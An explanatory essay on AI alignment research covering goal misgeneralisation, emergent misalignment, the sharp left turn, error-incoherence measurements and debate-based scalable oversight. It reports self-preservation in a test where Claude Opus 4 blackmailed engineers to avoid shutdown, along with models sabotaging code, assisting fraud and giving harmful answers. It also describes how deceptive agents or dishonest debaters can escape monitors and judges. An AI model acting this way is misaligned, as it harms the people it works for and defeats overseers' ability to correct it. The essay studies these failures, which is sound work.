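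Designers also have to know which features to vary in training. Another agent learned to find a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had indicated whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

Rare corrections also have little effect on training. If 2% of levels have a misplaced coin, a skilled player that always goes right loses at most 0.2 points per level on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training against the worst case instead, by concentrating on the levels with the most regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. Missing a misplaced coin then counts as a full 10-point loss, however rare such levels are. The method gave promising results but did not prevent goal misgeneralisation in all cases. It also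 depends on the level generator being able to produce levels that expose the wrong goal.

### The same failure in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A, then shuffled the options for the test. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. When trained on shuffled options instead, the same model got 67% right.

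The skill often survived, and some models worked out the correct number but selected A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, a judge model found this mismatch in 66% of test questions, though a simpler check of only the final numbers found it in 19%. The habit also spread to other subjects. On one question with a harmful option and an honest one, the biased 1.5B model picked the harmful option 84% of the time when it was listed as A, and never when it was listed as B. After further training on shuffled problems, two of the three runs of this model still chose A on about 84% of questions from unrelated subjects.

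Larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Size alone therefore doesn't prevent this. "Choose A" is also closer to a habit than a goal, and real training data are rarely so lopsided.

Training data also contains accidental patterns, however. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, ran an automated search for behaviour that commercial models had learned to apply in the wrong places. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Because the search looks for failures, its results don't show how common they are in ordinary use. When the researchers rephrased the prompts, the models still failed, on average, tens of percent of the time for most behaviours, so the failures weren't just flukes of wording. For Tülu 3, a model with public training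 data, the researchers traced several failures to particular patterns in that data.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training a language model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The rate was close to zero for weaker models and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Similar misalignment didn't appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching.

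Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and serves no particular goal. One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about what sort of character it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying a set of directions in a model's internal activity that exists before the harmful training. Removing these directions throughout that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been through it made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned.

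If bad conduct spreads through a shared character, good conduct might too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 alignment tests from outside its training. The gain was statistically significant on 30 of them, and three tests showed a significant decline. When the conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on code.

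Developers can also tell a language model which of several possible lessons to draw from its training, which the CoinRun agent's designers could not do. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model first read different documents about their intended values. In one set of documents, the model preferred certain cheeses because they were cheap. In the other, it preferred them because it liked American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

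The same method helped with a more serious problem, agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent takes harmful steps to avoid being replaced or to protect its goals. Training one model on documents explaining the intended principles, and then on simple example conversations, reduced the rate of agentic misalignment from 68% to 5%. Neither stage alone brought the rate close to 5%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. OpenAI trained copies of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved either well or badly. The two sets had the expected opposite effects on questions closely related to the documents. But in chat and agentic tests, the copies behaved much alike, and the one trained on bad AIs' behavior sometimes behaved better. The two studies don't contradict each other, because OpenAI's documents told stories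 instead of explaining principles, and no safety training followed them.

### A corridor with an extra square

In all these cases, the training data already contained the ambiguity. Ambiguity can also appear later, when the agent's picture of the world improves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal may have no clear meaning in its new ontology.

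De Blanc's small example is a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers that it has five. To keep using a utility function *U* defined on the old squares, it needs a map φ from new squares to old ones, so that it can value each new square *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)). De Blanc looked for maps in both directions that let each model predict the movements and sensations of the other as well as possible. The best result was:

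| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |

If the goal was to stand at the right end, the translation is easy, because only new square 5 matches old square 4. But if the goal was to stand on old square 3, new square 4 is worth 1 and new square 3 about 0.5, so the agent goes to square 4. That is correct if its owner wanted it one step from the right end, to leave room for a door, but wrong if she wanted it on the third square from the left, next to a socket. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the four-square corridor. The map reflects only how the corridor works and what the agent sees, not her reasons.

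The delivery robot could have the same problem. It knows only whole and broken vases. If it learns to recognise vases with a hairline crack, a chip or a glued repair, each kind could count as whole or broken. That makes 2³ = 8 translations of the penalty, and all of them agree about intact and shattered vases.

A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of what it senses, because its sensors stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the owner cares about the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. He describes his own method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

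### Would different minds form the same concepts?

Learned values could carry over to new situations if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. It holds that many kinds of mind, human and artificial, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. A goal stated in those concepts could then still apply when the lower-level details change. *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of trees, which an alien looking at Earth would probably group together as we do.

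In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when such a translation must exist. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable has to account for everything the two observations have in common. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers can also be worked out from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example, because it can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about one portion by examining another.

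The "only if" part has a short proof. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his variable, because it accounts for everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ share. Alice's variable must then be a function of *X*₁ and, by the same reasoning, also a function of *X*₂.

Natural latents don't always exist. A coin's exact bias accounts for what two batches of 1,000 flips have in common, but a single batch gives only a rough estimate of it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it translates. The theorem also requires both minds to make the same predictions about the observations, and a far more capable agent may predict many things differently. *What Values May an AI Learn?* doubts that kindness, helpfulness and honour are as natural as they seem to people, and suggests that love and laughter may be harder to learn for a mind without the matching brain circuitry.

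Evidence about real networks is mixed. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring how much similarity remained, the overall convergence largely disappeared. Networks still placed the same items close together, but not at similar distances.

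Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the overall convergence, so the question remains open. Agreement about which examples are neighbours is enough to recognise a typical act of kindness. It offers less assurance about strange cases far from any example, which a powerful optimiser might find. Even if the concept were shared perfectly, we would still need to make the agent care about it.

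### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that values will fail to carry over just when systems become most powerful. He calls this the sharp left turn. His argument can be put as three premises:

1. At some point, AI systems will begin to work very well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't.
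2. Their skills will carry over to these domains. Soares describes systems sliding into a capabilities "well", which suggests that the same general abilities are useful almost everywhere and that many routes lead to them.
3. Their values will not carry over equally well, because nothing comparable draws a system towards the intended ones.

If all three hold, alignment that worked in training will break when capability jumps. Unlike the treacherous turn, this doesn't require the system to have hidden anything.

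Human history seems to offer a precedent. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but Langosco and colleagues remark that people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible. Human abilities also grew enormously in a very short time by evolution's standards.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the second comparison. Almost everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, because its genes pass on very little of it. On Pope's account, human abilities took off when culture allowed learning to accumulate across generations. AI training already stores what a model learns in the model itself, so there is no similar bottleneck whose removal would cause a leap.

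*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from similar cases, since the mechanism is never quite the same. That is a fair reason to keep evolution as weak evidence, but it doesn't supply a mechanism for sudden capability growth in AI. One candidate would be something like culture, with agents building on each other's discoveries without waiting for their developers to retrain them. Pope's criticism concerns how suddenly capability grows, but values could also fail to carry over during gradual growth, though people would have more time to notice.

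Others think that values carry over more easily than skills, because judging whether an outcome is good usually takes less skill than bringing it about, and because language models are trained on a vast amount of text about human values before they learn to act. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* presents this argument alongside Soares's.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* gives a reason to doubt that learned values carry over. Suppose developers use human ratings to train a critic from scratch to predict reward. Honest answers usually earn good ratings, so the critic might learn to value honesty. But "say what the rater believes" is about as simple a rule, and it predicts the ratings better because it also fits cases where the rater is mistaken. The essay acknowledges that today's language models start from human reasoning, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice, but cautions that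 this starting point may matter less as developers add more reinforcement learning.

### What current models show about the premises

The shift from chatting to acting as agents is a small-scale test of the first two premises. Most of the alignment training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that this had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents with tools. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar experiment, in which standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks.

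In this case, capability did advance further than alignment. But developers had been training models for agentic work, so this was a gap in what the alignment training covered, and it is weak evidence about a sudden leap into domains that no training covered. The biased mathematics models are better evidence for the second premise, because on the shuffled test their reasoning often stayed correct but their choices did not.

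The third premise looks too strong for current models. Training that explains reasons carries over surprisingly far to new situations. When Anthropic trained a model on good responses to scenarios much like those in its test, misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's ethical deliberation to those responses brought the rate down to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model only advised users about their own dilemmas, achieved the same improvement. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These results and the health experiment suggest that a model's character can act as a kind of well for values.

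It can hold bad values as well as good ones, though, and Betley's results suggest that more capable models are pulled more strongly towards bad ones. New failures also keep appearing. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Good traits don't always survive later training either. Anthropic found that better-aligned versions of a model kept their lead through further reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at harmlessness. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), reinforcement learning on a written set of principles left a small open model giving fewer harmful answers than the original, but it also undid almost all of an earlier reduction in how often the model lied about facts.

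In all these tests, people can survive a failure and correct it. *What Values May an AI Learn?* calls the move to situations in which an AI could take over a "distributional leap", because a failure there would leave nobody able to repair the system. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Under close supervision, values need to carry over only to slightly unfamiliar situations before someone corrects them, provided the supervisors can recognise a mistake. If an autonomous system keeps learning and acting by itself, its values would have to carry over to far less familiar situations without that correction.

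## Do AI failures become more systematic as models and tasks grow?

An agent can be dangerous in the way Bostrom describes only if it pursues the same wrong goal from one day to the next and over many steps. The CoinRun agent did this on a small scale when it ran past the coin in level after level. But many AI failures look more like confusion, and the same system often succeeds on a second attempt.

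Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", and proposed the hot mess theory, that an agent's behaviour tends to be less coherent the more intelligent it is. In a small survey, some scientists ranked 60 machine-learning models, organisms, people and institutions by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains their behaviour. Living creatures, institutions and models were all ranked as less coherent the smarter they seemed. This is weak evidence, because the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and clever behaviour can look incoherent to someone who doesn't understand it.

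Sohl-Dickstein also noted that a less coherent agent may still be more effective if it is more capable, since effectiveness is roughly capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. For example, an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently achieves 30, while one with a capability of 10 that applies 80% achieves 8.

### Splitting an error in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They had models attempt each question many times and split the error into two parts:

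error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average attempt lies from the right answer, and variance is how widely attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is 0 when the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and 1 when all of its error comes from inconsistency between attempts.

A better model can have less error of both kinds and still be more incoherent. Suppose two delivery robots have to put parcels down on a mark:

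| Robot | Average miss | Typical scatter | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 8 cm | 6 cm | 64 | 36 | 100 | 36% |
| Newer | 2 cm | 4 cm | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

The newer robot is better in every respect. Its error-incoherence more than doubles only because its bias fell faster than its variance.

For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main version of the measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*:

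error = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[ *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*) ].

Here *y* is the distribution that puts all probability on the right answer, *f* is the model's distribution in one attempt, and *f̄* is the average of *f* over attempts (a geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one). The first term corresponds to squared bias, and the second is the variance.

Error-incoherence is easier to interpret for computer code, because each test either passes or fails. If a test passes in a fraction *p* of attempts, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The error-incoherence is then *p*, the chance that another attempt will pass the test after one has failed it.

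### What the models did

The study used four kinds of task, with at least 30 samples per question for the language models:

- GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. Both are multiple-choice.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real faults in software and the project's own tests check the result.
- Safety questions about matters such as self-preservation and accepting changes to one's goals, both with and without answer options.
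- A synthetic optimiser. The researchers trained small networks, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical bowl.

The main language models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes.

The clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held on all the tasks where the researchers could measure it. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so they also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length for GPQA and the median number of actions for SWE-bench. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often.

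Telling a model to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If the newer robot could average eight attempts, its variance would fall from 16 to 2 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 33%. But the paper acknowledges that averaging is impractical for the many real actions that happen only once.

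Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU questions at every difficulty level. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. As model size grew, bias fell at similar rates across difficulty levels, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions. Incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models.

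In the synthetic task, larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. However, these networks always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from using 4,096 starting points. For the language models, variance measured inconsistency between attempts at the same problem.

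In a summary they later revised, Hägele and colleagues see the results as some support for the view that future AI systems may fail mostly by accident, as factories do, and less often by pursuing a goal that nobody trained into them. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What a share of the error leaves out

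Error can be mostly variance whether the bias is large or small. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from the LessWrong forum, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but its total error is so small that it could pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer, meanwhile, counts as perfectly coherent because its error has no variance.

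In reply to the critique, one of the researchers said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", the term used in the conference abstract. Its summary explains that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur. These changes answer the complaint about the name, but they also make it harder to justify drawing conclusions about an agent's goals from the measure.

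Bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. The smallest synthetic networks missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry probably just has a false belief. Variance can also hide a wrong goal. Suppose an agent commits sabotage in 1% of its runs and does its job in the rest. Its error-incoherence is 99% by the pass-or-fail formula, even if the sabotage is identical each time.

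The tasks also don't test for deliberate deception. An agent that carried out a deceptive plan would be a clear case of bias in the paper's sense, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. Until then it would behave well, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, and there would be no error to measure. The safety questions don't fill this gap, because they collect only a model's statements about itself. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a well-defined right answer and that studying hidden goals requires other methods.

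The paper's results on length have other possible explanations. A short argument may support only the obvious answer to a question, while long arguments can make several wrong answers look plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of who answered it. A model might also write more because it is already uncertain which answer is right. Comparing attempts at the same question rules out neither explanation, and the paper doesn't investigate the mechanism. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) offers some support for a real effect of length in agents. It found that random choices made agents drift gradually away from the sequences of tool use that usually succeed, with each deviation adding to the last.

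Even if that is right, longer tasks need not make failures less systematic. Suppose each step of a task adds a random error of about 1 cm and a steady pull of 0.1 cm in one direction, with no correction. Random errors partly cancel, so variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, while squared bias grows with the square of that number. After 10 steps, the variance is 10 and the squared bias is 1, so the error-incoherence is 91%. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000 and the squared bias is 10,000, so the error-incoherence is only 9%. A weak but steady pull towards a wrong goal could therefore go unnoticed in short tests and still cause most of the error in a long project.

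The evidence on size is also mixed. The critique notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions, and calls the abstract selective for emphasizing cases where larger models were more incoherent. The revised summary calls the relationship inconsistent, but adds that more powerful models will probably take on longer and harder tasks. This shift supports the prediction only if tasks get harder faster than models improve, because a question that is hard for one model may be easy for its successor.

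The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence, which is that almost none of the systems that could produce a sequence of states act as optimisers of a fixed goal. But a property's rarity among possible systems matters little when developers train for it. Almost no possible systems write grammatical English, and training has produced systems that do.

Finally, the study covers only failures to do what training rewarded. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. The delivery robot's broken vase is a consistent failure of the second kind. Hägele and colleagues believe this second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate as models improve if the objective were badly specified. They therefore give relatively more weight to research on reward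 hacking.

### Evidence from newer models

The study dates from summer 2025, and its models are several generations older than today's. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 newer ones on 544 questions that are easy for people, with six attempts at each. Their results show how often four attempts would all fail:

| Model | Fails one attempt | Fails all four | Share of failures that remain |
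|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 71% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |

Retrying removes nearly half of the weakest model's failures and almost none of the strongest model's. This fits the earlier finding that errors on easy tasks become less incoherent as models improve. However, the trend is uneven, and GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures are on only about a dozen questions.

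These steady failures don't look goal-directed. Each question had three close variants, and failing one only weakly predicted failing the others. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture.

Failures can also be consistent on harder tasks. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt 50 SWE-bench tasks five times each. For most tasks, either all five attempts succeeded or none did. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, and 68% of its failed attempts were on tasks it never solved. Applying the pass-or-fail formula to whole tasks puts GPT-5's error-incoherence at about a quarter at most. Its wrong fixes for the same task also resembled each other more than they resembled fixes for unrelated tasks. Mehta attributes this to the model repeatedly misreading the problem, but fixes for the same task would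 probably share some features anyway.

*MortarBench* (2026) tested agents on mortgage applications, using two sets of documents for each question. It reports that an error on the first set made an error on the second 3 to 10.7 times as likely, and concludes that most errors come from false beliefs. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that knows the easy answers and guesses on hard questions would show a similar pattern. Repeating the same wrong answer is better evidence. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models followed paths through an image and reported a sequence of colours. When two attempts at an image both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, even though a great many sequences were possible.

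Other results are closer to the hot mess theory. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Consistency between runs had improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But their measure gives the top score both to a model that always succeeds and to one that always fails, so it doesn't show whether failures became more or less systematic.

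### Why the difference matters for alignment

If failures are mostly inconsistent, developers can use the methods engineers use to guard against accidents, such as repeating a calculation, comparing the results and requiring a check before any irreversible action. Sohl-Dickstein argues that incoherence would also be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent agent's wrong goal might go unnoticed. But inconsistent agents can still do great harm, because rare failures add up over many actions.

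If failures are mostly systematic, repeating a task gives false reassurance. A majority vote returns the same wrong answer, and a monitor that checks for disagreement finds none. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that acted consistently were more often right overall, but on the hardest tasks the pattern reversed for three of the four models. Simple prompting may not help either. When Mehta told agents to explain the fault, or to write a test for it, before editing any code, their success rates barely changed.

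Consistent failures have the advantage that developers can reproduce them. A single good test can expose the problem, and repeating the test shows whether a fix worked. This only holds if the agent doesn't behave differently when tested, and if somebody can tell the answer is wrong when every attempt gives the same one.

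## Can people supervise work they cannot check?

Training by human feedback, like testing, works only if somebody can tell good work from bad. People can judge a summary of a page they have read, but nobody can reliably judge a million lines of complicated code. If raters approve code that only looks right, training will produce more of it. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise work that people can't reliably judge. Most proposals have AI systems help the human judge. Another approach is to train the model on judgments that will often be wrong, and rely on it to learn more than the judge knows.

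### Help from earlier agents

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes recursive reward modelling, which builds up the user's ability to judge work in stages. She trains a first agent on tasks she can judge alone. That agent helps her judge the work of a second, the second helps with a third, and so on. For example, if the new agent has to write a fantasy novel, she can't read every draft, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is easier than writing the novel, and she trains the helpers in the same way.

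The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking a bare "yes" takes as much work as answering the question. According to the paper, the assumption should hold again if the agent must explain its answer, because explanations are usually easier to check than to write.

The helpers must also cover everything that matters. If none of them checks the novel's ending, the writing agent can do anything with it. Errors may build up from one agent to the next, too. Suppose the first agent misjudges 0.1% of cases. If each agent makes twice as many errors as its helper, the tenth misjudges 51%. If training instead halves the inherited errors at each step and adds new ones in 0.1% of cases, the error rate never reaches 0.2%. The paper leaves open which is closer to the truth.

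### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, make the helper an opponent:

1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things.
4. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing many such games.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because Alice can win only by naming one that Bob can't beat.

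Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To work out which problems debate could solve if that were true, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a computer program whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. On its own, such a program can solve problems in the class P, and it can solve problems in NP if one agent proposes solutions for it to check. If the agents play perfectly, debates whose length also grows polynomially can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

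For example, suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie below 500,000. If she gives the correct figure, 41,538, her total implies 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many, so Bob points to that half. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. But Bob needs to know the true count in every range, which is possible in the theorem because it assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power.

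The 2018 paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge then favoured the true digit over every possible false one for 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the dishonest agent didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. The setting also helped the honest agent because neither agent could falsify pixels and every image had one correct label.

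### Judges who err and questions without exact answers

People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people to test whether debate overcomes this. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, and about half the judges began with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. With a single adviser arguing for one answer, a set-up known as consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

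Skilled debaters can also exploit the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would also select for effective tricks.

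Many questions also lack an answer as exact as a digit or a count. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people about physics problems, in which dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant. As a remedy, the opponent could question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. Judges also decided which answer was better, rather than which was true.

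Probabilities needed a different remedy. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so the honest debater's average penalty is 0.10 and the dishonest debater's is 0.18. These rules make answers more precise, but they don't help a judge who has no clear standard for which answer is better.

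### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. For example, a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is practically impossible. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says, for each range, that it contains no factor. To identify a false statement, the honest debater would have to find a factor. If they guessed at random, they would almost certainly pick a true statement.

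A judge could learn to distrust this trick. The physics debates were more worrying because their dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. A debater builds such an argument by picking a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then defending that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated several false claims that nobody has caught. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In both cases, one side says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there must be one, and nearly every step the judge inspects is sound.

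This weakens the hope that explanations are easier to check than to produce. An expert may know an answer from experience but be unable to justify it to a layperson in a reasonable number of steps.

### Two repairs and what they assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent names one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The honest side needs little more computation than the task takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

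A second version allows for people who answer the same question differently. Suppose an AI is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and says that three-quarters of people would find a certain study flawed. If its opponent disputes this, raters look at the study, and the AI wins if close to three-quarters of them agree with it. The guarantee requires that small shifts in human answers have limited effects:

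change in the probability of the final verdict ≤ *K* × largest change in the probability of any human answer.

The number of judgements then grows with *K*², but not with the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on a disputed step, though a tighter analysis would presumably lower that.

The method also needs a complete argument that people can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own computation is short. The theorem uses human judgement as the standard of truth, so it doesn't establish what happens on questions that people consistently get wrong.

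*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an easier job than finding the flaw, so that the debaters don't have to write everything out. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. If Alice named the right direction, her reward is larger the further off Bob was.

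Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims that must all be true, and both she and Bob know that one is false but not which. Bob can say that one is false without identifying it. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, and her conclusion has no chance. If Alice says that 90% is too low for one of the subclaims, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing by obfuscating.

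But Bob could say the same about an honest argument in which all ten subclaims are true. Alice would gain only 0.1 by exposing his error about a subclaim, even though he was completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If the conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

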